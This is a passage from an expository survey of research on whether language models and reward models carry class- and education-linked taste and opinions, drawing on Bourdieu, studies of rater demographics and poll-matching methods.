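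Models can therefore produce at least two very different rankings of the same films. A human critic might do the same, naming *Yojimbo* as a favourite but suggesting something else for a family evening. This weakens the claim that chatbots impose critics' taste on their users, because models may not show that taste at all when asked for a recommendation. But a correlation of 0.3 does not show which films moved up, and Jee and Shaw tried only one recommendation wording. Many real requests, such as asking which of this year's films are worth seeing, fall somewhere between the two kinds of question. Jee and Shaw warn that models may answer some of these with the critics' ranking when the user wanted an enjoyable evening.

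The wording also matters for Bourdieu's theory, because someone with cultural goodwill might call the acclaimed film better and still prefer to watch the hit. The models chose acclaimed films even when asked what they themselves liked, as a person with legitimate taste would. The link to class comes from separate research, the British survey by Bennett, Savage and colleagues, in which art-house cinema appealed mostly to professionals and university graduates. Jee and Shaw had no human participants, so they could not compare the models' choices with those of graduates and non-graduates.

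Of the cases with published results, Jee and Shaw's study is the closest test of legitimate taste in what models produce. But all eight models had gone through both pretraining and later tuning, and Jee and Shaw leave open whether the preference came from critics' writing, from raters or from both.

### Class in the text that models learn from

Text carries a class ranking of culture before human raters give any feedback. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, found this ranking in *word embeddings*, a simpler forerunner of today's language models. An embedding learns from text alone to give each word a position in a space of several hundred dimensions, with words used in similar contexts close together.

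To find a direction in this space that represents affluence, Kozlowski and colleagues took pairs of opposites such as "rich" and "poor" or "prosperous" and "bankrupt". They subtracted the position of the poor word from that of the rich one and averaged the results:

affluence direction = average of (rich word − poor word)

A word's class association is the cosine of the angle between its vector and this direction. It is positive for words used in the same contexts as "rich", negative for words used in the same contexts as "poor" and near zero for words associated with neither. In an embedding trained on news articles, opera scored as high-class and rap as low-class.

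Kozlowski and colleagues checked the method by asking 398 Americans to rate 59 foods, sports, kinds of music and other items from "very working class" to "very upper class". The ratings had correlations of 0.53 to 0.58 with the items' positions in three embeddings, so the embeddings captured about a third of the variation in people's class associations. The correlations were higher, at 0.76 to 0.90, for how masculine or feminine people considered the items.

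They then used text from millions of books to trace these associations through the twentieth century. The direction for cultivation, built from words for refined and unrefined taste, stayed close to the directions for education and morality, so writers tended to discuss refinement in the same contexts as virtue. A model trained on such books could easily learn the idea that cultivated taste is good taste, which Bourdieu called misrecognition. Education also became closely linked with affluence over the century, independently of its link with cultivation.

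The books over-represent what Kozlowski and colleagues call a "literary public". In a 2018 draft of the study, they contrasted this with Bourdieu's diagrams, which placed people and tastes in a single social space. An embedding reflects how the text's writers see that space. Film criticism probably gives a similarly partial view, because people who write at length about Japanese cinema are likely to admire it.

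As in the Danish survey, however, knowing a ranking doesn't mean following it. These results show that models could have learned the hierarchy from text, but not that they learned to prefer what it ranks highest.

Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, extend the approach to today's models. They argue that simulations with language models are valuable for measuring patterns across a whole culture, even if the simulations don't reproduce how individuals think. On that view, a model's ranking of films is evidence about writing on film as a whole. But they add that models now shape the culture they are used to measure. If chatbots praise acclaimed films in text that later models learn from, the preference could partly sustain itself, and its origin would become harder to trace.

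### Filtering text for quality

Developers also decide which text a model learns from. OpenAI used an automatic quality filter to select web pages for GPT-3, its 2020 model. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. It scores a text by how much it resembles books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit rather than random web pages. The researchers applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, then compared the scores with data on each school's area.

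Newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small when the others were held constant. The average score rose by one percentage point with a 17-point increase in the share of adults who had degrees, or with a doubling of house prices. Newspapers from an area where 70 percent of adults had degrees would score about three points higher than those from an area where 20 percent did. All the school and area features together explained 14 percent of the variation between schools. The data described places, not the families of the students who wrote the articles.

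Subject and style affected the score more. Among opinion articles, those about the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The filter did not distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones. It also scored prizewinning poetry and plays below fan fiction, so its standard was closer to a newspaper's or an encyclopedia's than to literary taste.

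The study shows how filtering training text for quality can introduce a class skew into a model even when no human raters are involved. It does not explain why models choose *Pather Panchali*. Gururangan and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, and other developers have used different filters.

### Separating pretraining from feedback

The film study contains some indirect evidence that the preference came from pretraining rather than human feedback. Four companies in three countries produced models with similar preferences, and these companies are more likely to have trained on the same web pages than to have hired the same raters. Raters also probably see few direct comparisons between films. Neither point is conclusive, because data companies supply raters to more than one developer, and a rater who rewards learned-sounding answers in general might push a model towards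 critics' favourites without comparing two films.

Better evidence comes from comparing different models trained on the same raters' choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same preference data to train reward models built on Llama and Gemma. The Llama version gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to forms of "Love".

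More generally, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The raters were the same for both, so they cannot explain the difference. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in Llama and Gemma after pretraining alone.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from the two starting models, using identical settings and preference data. The gap between the resulting models was widest at the start and narrowed during training. With about 77,000 comparisons, it stopped narrowing a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, and even that was not enough when one of the starting models was Alibaba's Qwen. Raters' choices therefore make reward models more alike, but slowly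 and sometimes incompletely.

Reward models from different developers may also agree partly because many are built on the same base models. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench test in December 2024 were built on Meta's Llama 3 models.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern in politeness. They gave models scenarios such as what someone would tell a friend who had baked a bad cake, and used the answers to estimate how much weight a model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on two sets of preference data, using two training methods. Data that emphasised harmlessness moved both models towards kindness, and data that emphasised truthfulness and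 following instructions moved them towards being informative. But the two models still differed after training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the method. The developers had already tuned both models, so some of the lasting difference may have come from earlier feedback.

Neither experiment measured taste in films, books or music. The method can also detect only differences between starting models. If every large collection of web text favours acclaimed films, models trained on those collections will share that preference, and replacing Llama with Gemma will not reveal it.

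The ranking seems more likely to have come from text than from raters, because text contains decades of criticism, whereas raters would have had to judge thousands of particular films. But the models also had a different ranking for general audiences. Tuning may have influenced which of the two they produced when prompted for their own preference, as it changed how often Llama used words like "underscore".

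The film question could help settle this if researchers put it to the pretrained and tuned versions of the same model. A pretrained model may not follow instructions, but researchers can measure the probability it gives to each answer. In an invented example, the pretrained version chooses the acclaimed film 70 percent of the time and the tuned version 85 percent, so tuning has raised the odds from 2.33 to 5.67, a factor of 2.43. Under the rule that Slocum and colleagues proved, with a penalty weight of 0.1, raters who chose the acclaimed film only 52.2 percent of the time could have produced that shift. Researchers would also have to test the model between stages, as *The One-Word Census* did, to check whether the example answers had caused the shift rather than the raters.

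## Whose survey opinions reward models score highest

Pollsters record each respondent's schooling, income and region, so opinion polls let researchers compare models with particular groups of people, which the film experiment did not. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) put poll questions to seven public reward models and compared the scores with the answers of 60 American groups. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, although most raters have degrees. People earning under $30,000 a year were also among the closest matches.

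### Turning scores into a match with a group

The questions came from OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built from Pew Research Center polls for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* One question asks how much weak regulation of major corporations contributes to economic inequality, with four answers from "a great deal" to "not at all".

Elle used 493 questions whose answers have a natural order. For each one, the reward model received the question, the list of options and one of the answers, and gave that answer a score. After repeating this for every option, Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

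share of an answer = exp(its score)/sum of exp(score) over all the answers

With only two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If the four answers scored 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, their shares would be about 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent.

The next step compares these shares with a group's answers. Suppose that members of the group split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other, counting both how much moves and how many places it moves. Here it is 0.36. With N answers, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the match is

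match = 1 − distance/(N − 1)

This gives 1 − 0.36/3, or 0.88. Elle averaged the match over all the questions, ranked the groups for each reward model and checked whether the seven models ranked them in a similar order.

The reward models mostly ranked demographic groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. Agreement was very high on income (0.91) and political party (0.83), but much lower on region (0.45) and education (0.42). The good match with low earners is therefore a more consistent finding than the match with Southerners or people with little schooling. If seven models ordered six levels of schooling at random, an average correlation as high as 0.42 would occur less than one time in a hundred. But the models were not independent, since three came from the same project, OpenAssistant.

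Elle also tried prompting the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, such as someone with a certain level of education. This did not reliably improve the match with that group's opinions.

### Language models before and after tuning

Two years earlier, Santurkar and colleagues had found almost the opposite in some of OpenAI's models. They tested nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 questions and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter of each answer. They calculated each model's match with each group in the same way. The table shows the results for five OpenAI models.

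| Model | Less than high school | Postgraduate | Under $30,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada, pretrained | 0.835 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| davinci, pretrained | 0.801 | 0.775 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-001, tuned | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002, tuned | 0.750 | 0.766 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| text-davinci-003, tuned | 0.684 | 0.716 | 0.692 | 0.708 |

The pretrained models showed the same pattern as Elle's reward models. They matched the least educated and the poorest respondents best, and matched Southerners better than people from other regions. The last two tuned models reversed the order for education and income, but AI21's tuned model kept it. Text-davinci-003 also matched Democrats (0.718) better than Republicans (0.679).

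Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models best matched the opinions of groups resembling the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and had degrees. They warned against concluding that the contractors caused the match, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial models.

Text-davinci-003 also matched every group in the table less well than davinci did, so it is slightly misleading to say that tuning moved these models towards educated people. The match fell by 0.117 for people who had not finished high school and by 0.059 for postgraduates. It fell mainly because text-davinci-003 typically gave one answer a probability above 99 percent, while real groups disagree among themselves. For instance, its answers implied an approval rating of more than 99 percent for Joe Biden, which no large group of Democrats would give. Strong optimisation can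 turn a moderate majority into this kind of near-unanimity.

The raters' choices may not have caused the reversal, either. The reversal already appears in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI made by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, according to Santurkar and colleagues. OpenAI also built that model from a different pretrained model, so comparing text-davinci-002 with davinci does not isolate the effect of tuning.

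### Matching a divided group by having no opinion

A model's answers can match a group's well without reflecting any of the group's opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 language models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled "A". Once the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the pretrained models spread their probability almost evenly across the answers, whatever the question. Tuned models varied more, but GPT-4's answers were closer to the American population's than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

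A model that spreads its answers evenly will automatically match a more divided group better. In the invented example, a model that gave each answer 25 percent would have a match of 0.83 with the group that split 40, 30, 20 and 10, but only 0.65 with a more united group that split 70, 20, 5 and 5.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this accounts for much of the earlier pattern. In the Pew polls, low earners gave the most evenly spread answers of any income group, and the pretrained models had matched them best. The same was true of moderates among the political groups. The researchers suggested that the apparent shift towards educated and wealthy people after tuning could also be an artefact of how the models respond to the labels and order of the answer options.

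Santurkar's own figures also support this. Among the pretrained models, ada matched respondents best at every level of education, though it has only 350 million parameters compared with davinci's 175 billion. Ada could easily have matched best because its answers were the least definite, since so small a model is unlikely to understand the public best.

Softmax also depends on the size of the scores, which is a problem for reward models. As Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) point out in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, each reward model has its own scale, so the gaps between scores are not comparable across models. In the invented example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 match the united group better than the divided one, by 0.94 to 0.88. Dividing every score by ten keeps the answers in the same order but makes their shares more equal. The scores then match the divided group better, by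 0.86 to 0.68.

This change need not affect the chatbot, because training on the smaller scores with a penalty weight of 0.01 has the same ideal result as training on the original scores with a weight of 0.1. Elle argues that the order of the groups matters more than the absolute match, because training depends on relative rewards. But the example shows that the order can also depend on the scale. One check would be to run a perfectly even spread through Elle's method. If the even spread ranked the groups in the same order as the reward models did, the reward models' ranking would not be evidence of shared opinions.

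But flat answers do not explain everything about pretrained language models. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoided answer letters by having models respond in their own words, as if in an interview, and then using another language model to sort the responses into the poll's categories. They tested three pairs of pretrained and tuned models on 59 economic questions and compared the results with the answers of the American public and six groups within it.

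The pretrained models came closer to people's answers than an even spread of answers did in 20 of 21 comparisons, so they had learned something about public opinion. For the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers rose from 0.443 to 0.643 after tuning, compared with 0.582 for an even spread. The tuned models' responses were also much more alike. This supports the finding that tuning narrows the range of opinions, but Grief-Albert and colleagues did not compare people with different amounts of schooling.

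### Where the reward models' answers may have come from

Elle tested the reward models in 2024, and several date from 2023. Some were trained partly on labels written by AI. Starling, for example, was trained on another model's rankings of answers. All seven reward models ranked the groups in a broadly similar order, including those trained on human choices, which suggests that AI labels are not why the models did not match graduates.

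Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that AI labels can carry opinions. They trained "teacher" models to favour one group's poll answers, then had them answer mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and language puzzles. Smaller models trained only on those answers still moved towards the teacher's side on the poll questions. This makes Elle's result harder to explain, because if the AI that labelled the data resembled text-davinci-003, its labels should have pushed reward models towards educated people's opinions.

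A more likely source is the pretrained model that each reward model started from. Christian and colleagues showed that reward models can keep their starting model's preferences even after training on tens of thousands of comparisons. Liu and colleagues gave a Llama model a preference for one political party's opinions, then trained it with direct preference optimisation. Data split evenly between the two parties barely changed that preference, and removing a strong preference required data in which a clear majority of examples favoured the other party.

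Ordinary preference data probably contain few direct choices between opinions on gun laws or corporate regulation. If so, the raters had little chance to change what the pretrained model had learned on those subjects, including a tendency to give flat answers. This would explain why the reward models resembled ada and davinci more than text-davinci-003. It would also mean that Elle's ranking is weak evidence about the raters.

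Another reason for caution is that reward models learn from complete replies to requests, while Elle had them score fragments such as "A very good thing". The order of the scores was stable when Elle varied the layout of one question, but Elle did not test replies in full sentences.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the way researchers pose a task can greatly change reward models' choices. They had the models choose between morally acceptable and unacceptable actions. One leading model chose the acceptable action in 39.4 percent of pairs with the standard wording, and in 99.6 percent when the prompt included an explicit instruction.

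### Opinions and tastes

A reliable match between reward models' scores and less educated people's opinions would not refute the prediction that the models favour educated taste. The prediction drawn from Bourdieu is about answers with the same content but a different manner, while the choices in a poll differ in what they assert. Someone who picks a restrained retirement card over a rhyming one, for example, has not expressed a view on taxes. A reward model could therefore score graduates' prose highest and still match the poll answers of people who left school early.

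Elle's result does count against the looser assumption that a reward model trained on graduates' ratings will resemble graduates in every respect. Raters can influence only what their comparisons cover, and they may compare the tone and layout of answers thousands of times without revealing what they think about immigration.

### Studies of newer models

Later work has repeated parts of these studies. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) put 1,506 OpinionQA questions to GPT-4.1, whose answers matched those of Democrats (0.709) better than those of Republicans (0.662). The gap of 0.047 is slightly larger than text-davinci-003's gap of 0.039, so the political lean that Santurkar and colleagues found also appears in a newer OpenAI model. But this test also relied on the probabilities of answer letters, and *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that the method of obtaining a model's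 answers strongly affects how well they match those of individual people.

Liu and colleagues included education in their main experiment. They chose 156 questions on which the most common answer differed between two education groups, then trained three pretrained models on mixtures of the two groups' answers. On questions covered in training, the models favoured the majority answer in the training data more strongly than the data did. If 70 percent of the examples gave one group's answer, for instance, the model would give that answer more than 70 percent of the time. Having the models reason before answering reduced this exaggeration. On questions outside the training data, the models shifted in the same direction, but by less.

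So tuning on data that contain one education group's opinions can give a model those opinions and exaggerate them. The exaggeration appeared after supervised fine-tuning alone, which fits the reversal in text-davinci-002. But Liu and colleagues created the imbalance themselves, so their experiment does not show that commercial preference data have one.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested far more reward models than Elle did, 27 in all, but they measured stereotypes, safety and moral judgement rather than agreement with different groups' opinions. None of these later studies ranked education groups by their match with a reward model. To learn whether Elle's result holds for current reward models, researchers would need to score full-sentence answers, include an even spread of answers for comparison and test the pretrained model behind each reward model. They could then add pairs of replies that express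 the same opinion in formal and plain styles, to test whether a reward model that matches one group's opinions also favours that group's taste.

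## How much of raters' disagreement class and education explain

The film and opinion studies tested models after training, so they cannot show whether raters from different classes choose different answers. Most of the predictions drawn from Bourdieu depend on such a difference. Researchers have compared raters' choices by age, gender, race and sometimes education, but hardly ever by class.

In *Impoverished Language Technology*, Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024) searched a large archive of research on language technology for titles and abstracts that mentioned class, caste, income or similar terms. They found 78 papers, of which about 20 did more than mention the subject in passing. Nine of these measured income and five measured education. Three collected data on socioeconomic status but never used it.

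Developers often don't ask raters about their class or education. According to *Aya Model* (2024), the people who compared that multilingual model's answers had varied careers and levels of education, but nobody formally recorded these details. The researchers wrote that they did not believe raters' backgrounds had affected the data. They may be right, but they had no records to check this against. Their remark resembles what Bourdieu called misrecognition, though one sentence in an appendix is weak evidence of what developers think.

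### Ways to measure class

Researchers usually measure class by occupation, education and income. They can also ask people to place themselves on the MacArthur ladder, which has ten rungs from the least to the most privileged. Psychologists recommend combining these measures, but that takes at least four questions, and many people consider questions about income rude.

The Great British Class Survey drew on Bourdieu's work to measure class more broadly, covering savings and housing, the standing of people's acquaintances, and activities such as going to the theatre or to football matches. The researchers derived seven classes from more than 160,000 responses. These classes are poorly suited to testing whether class predicts taste, because the researchers already used taste to assign people to them.

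Parents' occupation avoids that problem and comes closest to the upbringing that Bourdieu thought forms a person's habitus. A rater's own occupation is still worth recording, but many raters are between careers, and their current job may be only weakly related to their upbringing.

Education is the measure of class that researchers most often have for raters, but it is a weak one. A judge's daughter and a bricklayer's daughter with the same degree count as identical, although Bourdieu found that family background affected taste among people with equal qualifications. Education also separates few raters from the rest in a pool where five in six have degrees. Differences between graduates and other raters may reflect skill rather than class.

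### POPQUORN

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, by Pei and Jurgens, has the most useful data on education. Its dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 judgments and pieces of writing from 1,484 Americans, recruited to match the population by sex, age and race, but not education. Different participants rated how offensive Reddit comments were, rated how polite emails were, answered questions about a passage, or rewrote emails to be more polite.

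For three of the tasks, Pei and Jurgens estimated the effect of education while holding age, gender, race and the text constant. The table shows how people with degrees differed from those who had finished only high school.

| Task | Raters | College degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, 1 to 5 | 262 | −0.015 | +0.052 |
| Politeness, 1 to 5 | 506 | −0.145 | −0.135 |
| Reading accuracy, 0 to 1 | 459 | +0.027 | +0.060 |

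Neither difference in offensiveness ratings was statistically significant. In reading, the only significant difference was the advantage of people with graduate degrees, which shows how education can reflect skill.

The politeness result is more relevant to taste. People with degrees rated the same emails less polite than others did, perhaps because they expect more formality at work. Pei and Jurgens suggest that people of higher status see the same message differently. The education gap was modest, at less than a fifth of the increase when the emails were rewritten to be more polite, which raised their average rating from 2.8 to 3.6. Some age groups differed by twice as much as graduates and others did.

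The analysis probably overstates how certain the politeness gap is, because it treated each person's roughly 50 ratings as independent. If a tenth of the variation in ratings came from some people habitually rating more generously than others, the true standard error would be about 2.4 times the published one. The gap would still be nearly four standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

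### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of chatbot answers, unlike POPQUORN, whose raters judged emails and comments. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers steered many of them towards values and controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

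Each rating in PRISM links to a profile that gives the participant's education and employment status, such as full-time work or study, but not their occupation, income or anything about their parents. About 59 percent of participants had a degree, and several hundred did not.

Kirk and colleagues found that participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced what they talked about and which models they preferred. Among participants from Africa, one Mistral model ranked seven places higher than overall, and among participants from Asia, a Llama model ranked seven places lower. But only 118 participants were born in Africa and 60 in Asia, and Kirk and colleagues found even rankings based on 100 people unreliable.

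They also simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, other Americans tended to get a model they rated lower. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole population was no worse than when a representative group chose, but people who were not white were worse off. In the same way, a pool of graduates could choose a model that left people without degrees worse off without lowering the average rating. No model was the favourite of a majority, and the best one won only 45 percent of the time against the other models a participant saw.

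Kirk and colleagues' main analyses compared people by region, gender, ethnicity, religion and age, but not by education. The data are public, so anyone could repeat the comparisons for people with and without degrees. This would be a limited test of taste, because the researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for style.

### Predicting one person's judgment

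If background strongly shaped judgment, knowing a rater's background should help predict their ratings. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used ten sets of ratings to calculate the share of variation that raters' recorded traits explained, after allowing for differences between the texts.

In POPQUORN, all the raters' recorded traits together explained 1.4 percent of the variation in politeness ratings and 2.9 percent of the variation in offensiveness ratings. Differences between the texts explained about 44 percent of the variation in politeness ratings. The highest figure for traits in the ten sets was 10.6 percent, from a study that also asked about attitudes and behaviour. By comparison, the traits recorded in an American election survey, which included political attitudes, explained 72 percent of the variation in how people voted.

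Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tried to predict whether 5,002 Americans would judge online comments toxic. Their program learned each rater's habits from that person's other judgments. Adding the rater's gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions, and putting raters into random groups worked just as well. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

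Background could add little in that experiment, because the program already had examples of each person's judgments. A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), also tested predictions for raters who were not in the training data. It trained a Llama model on 147,297 ratings from five collections, including POPQUORN's ratings of politeness and offensiveness. Adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions for raters who were in the training data, but most of the gain was for people with a combination of traits that nobody else shared, so the model was using the combination to identify the person. The traits were almost no help in predicting the ratings of new people.

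This is good evidence that a developer can't use a few demographic questions to predict how someone will judge a text. It is weaker evidence about class, because none of these collections appears to have recorded what raters' parents did for a living. Hu and Collier note that unmeasured life experience may explain some of the remaining variation.

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o and Claude to rate POPQUORN's texts as people of a given background would, and found that gender, race and age notably affected the ratings. These effects appear in simulated ratings, and a model could easily exaggerate a difference that hardly exists among human raters.

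*Who and What?* (2026) looked for effects of raters' backgrounds that appear only in certain combinations. In ratings of offensive language from several countries, self-reported socioeconomic status mattered for raters in Egypt and China. About 40 percent of the effects the analysis retained involved a rater's traits together with particular features of the text. But when the researchers ran the analysis separately on two halves of the raters, at least one effect appeared in only one half.

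### A small effect on each person and a large one on the pool

Even a trait that barely helps to predict individuals' choices can shift a pool's average. Suppose graduates choose the more formal of two answers 55 percent of the time and other people 45 percent. As in the earlier example, graduates make up 42 percent of the target population and 84 percent of the pool.

In the population, the formal answer wins 0.42 × 0.55 + 0.58 × 0.45 = 49.2 percent of comparisons. The share of the variation in choices that education explains is

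0.42 × 0.58 × (0.55 − 0.45)²/(0.492 × 0.508) = 0.0097

or about 1 percent. Someone who knew a person's education could guess their choice correctly 55 percent of the time. Without knowing it, always guessing the plain answer would be right 50.8 percent of the time. Education is nearly useless for predicting an individual.

In the pool, though, the formal answer wins 0.84 × 0.55 + 0.16 × 0.45 = 53.4 percent of comparisons, so the majority preference is reversed. A model that starts out writing each answer half the time and is trained with a penalty weight of 0.1 would write the formal answer 80 percent of the time after training on the pool's preferences and 42 percent after training on the population's.

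Individual quirks mostly cancel out over thousands of choices, but having too many graduates always shifts the average in the same direction. With 10,000 independent choices, chance would typically move the average by about half a percentage point, and the skew here is 4.2 points. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that developers usually treat each rater's choice as a random draw from the whole population. Collecting more choices from the same pool makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the population's preference.

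The percentages are invented, and the effect is large partly because the population is almost evenly divided. POPQUORN's real figures give a smaller shift. Doubling the share of graduates from 42 to 84 percent would lower the average politeness rating by 0.42 × 0.145, or about 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

That shift might not affect a reward model, because rating every email 0.145 points lower leaves their order unchanged. It would matter only if graduates and others responded differently to some feature of the text, such as formality. The average gaps that Pei and Jurgens published can't show whether they do. Analyses that combine raters' traits with text features, like those in *Who and What?*, are better evidence, but so far they cover offensive language rather than style.

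### How people of different classes use chatbots

The class of chatbot users is better documented than the class of raters. Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 of their real requests to chatbots. They counted people on the bottom three rungs of the MacArthur ladder as lower class and those on the top three as upper class. Their first round of recruitment found mostly middle-class people, so they then recruited more from the lower and upper classes.

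People who placed themselves in a higher social class used chatbots more often, and used them more for writing, coding and analysing data. Lower-class participants used them more for brainstorming, general knowledge and conversation, and were more likely to greet and thank the chatbot. Their requests averaged 27.0 words, compared with 22.3 for the middle class and 18.4 for the upper class, and used slightly more concrete words.

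Bassignana and colleagues suspect that upper-class users need fewer words because they have larger vocabularies, but their measures of vocabulary showed no significant difference. The tasks may instead explain the shorter requests, since a request to proofread something can be very short. A simple program that guessed users' class from their requests did better than always guessing the largest class but was still often wrong.

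These differences affect what a developer should count as the target population. If the target is everyone who might use a chatbot, feedback from current users will over-represent people who feel well off, because they use chatbots most. Current users' feedback is representative by definition if the target is current users weighted by how much they use the product, but this leaves out people who have not found chatbots useful.

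The survey's respondents did not choose between answers. Someone who writes "hello" and "thank you" may want a warmer reply than someone who types four words, or may just be polite. But the survey also collected parents' education and occupations, which shows that researchers can measure class properly in an online study.

### Raters' class origin

*Born With a Silver Spoon?* (Singh, Keshari and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing class origin. Two raters from rich families and two from poor ones judged 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether a mother who steals supplements for her malnourished child or the pharmacist who catches her is in the wrong. Agreement was high within each pair, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.79, but the kappa between rich and poor raters was only 0.14.

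With only two raters on each side, any other difference between the pairs could have produced this large apparent effect of class. The direction is also unexpected, since the raters from rich families sided with the poor person in 47 percent of cases and those from poor families in 36 percent. The raters' current incomes matched their upbringing, so the study could not separate the effects of the two. Singh and colleagues used the judgments to test existing language models and did not train a reward model on them.

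No published study appears to trace raters' class origin through to a trained reward model. Existing methods would be enough to do so. Researchers could recruit four groups of 400 people from one country: graduates and non-graduates whose parents had professional or managerial jobs, and graduates and non-graduates whose parents did manual or routine work. They would ask participants what job each parent had when the participant was about 14, and record participants' income and the class they place themselves in.

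Everyone would judge the same 50 pairs of answers, or pairs drawn from the same larger set. The two answers in each pair would be equally long and differ only in manner. In a few extra pairs, one answer would contain a factual error, to test whether the groups differ in skill.

Each participant would choose the better-written answer in one session and the answer they would rather receive in another. The order of the sessions and the position of the answers would vary, because position can distort the results. In a company's pilot test of taste, reported in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the item that experts preferred came first in 95.6 percent of pairs, so a program that always picked the first item would have agreed with the experts that often.

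The instructions for the second question could follow *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which asked 3,603 people in five countries to judge by their own opinion rather than a rubric. That project's supplier paid participants $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. A test of class should use the same pay rate for everyone, so that differences in pay don't affect how much effort people make.

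The groups would make 160,000 choices in all. At a minute per choice and $15 an hour, paying the raters would cost about $40,000. If a tenth of the variation in choices came from stable differences between people, the study could reliably detect a gap of three or four percentage points between any two groups.

The researchers would then train a reward model for each group and each question, eight in total, from the same pretrained model with the same settings. Reward models trained on different people's choices will always differ somewhat, so the researchers would also divide the participants into random groups of the same size and train reward models on those groups' choices. Class would matter only if the reward models for different classes differed more on new pairs than the reward models for the random groups did.

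It would be strong evidence of cultural goodwill if the reward models differed in how they ranked answers by how much people would like to receive them, but ranked them similarly by how well they were written. Graduates from working-class families would be the most informative group. Schooling would explain the difference if they chose as other graduates did, and upbringing would explain it if they chose more like non-graduates from similar families. Bourdieu expected both to matter, and his theory predicts that upbringing would affect choices more for a retirement card than for an essay, because schools teach essay writing.

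## Choosing whose taste should count and correcting the data

Correcting for skew requires deciding whose taste the data should reflect. In the running example, degree holders choose the formal answer, A, 70 percent of the time, and other people choose it 40 percent of the time. Because 84 percent of the raters have degrees, compared with 42 percent of the population, A wins 65.2 percent of comparisons instead of 52.6 percent. Lowering A's share to 52.6 percent is an improvement only if the developer should follow the whole population's taste. The developer might have good reasons to follow its own editors, the best judges of prose, or each user separately instead.

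### What raters are for

Coyne distinguishes three roles that a developer can give to raters, and a class skew means something different in each.

Raters may *extend the designers' judgement* by answering as the designers would if they had the time. In that case, the designers should hire people who are likely to agree with them, and can overrule any rater they think is wrong. InstructGPT is an example, since OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If the designers are graduates who like restrained prose, a pool skewed toward people who share that taste would serve them better than one that mirrored the public.

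Raters may instead provide evidence. To check whether a dose of medicine is correct, the developer needs people who know, and having a disproportionate number of graduates may help. Coyne adds that questions about harm call for a variety of raters, because people often notice dangers to themselves that outsiders miss. When the developer wants to learn what the public likes or finds offensive, the raters serve as a poll sample, and a skewed sample gives a biased estimate. Removing raters who disagree with the designers would then make the estimate worse.

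Finally, raters may *hold authority* as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer a reason to act whether or not those decisions are correct. Coyne thinks raters can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has consented to their authority. A pool in which 84 percent of raters have degrees would lack it even if the pool's choices matched the public's.

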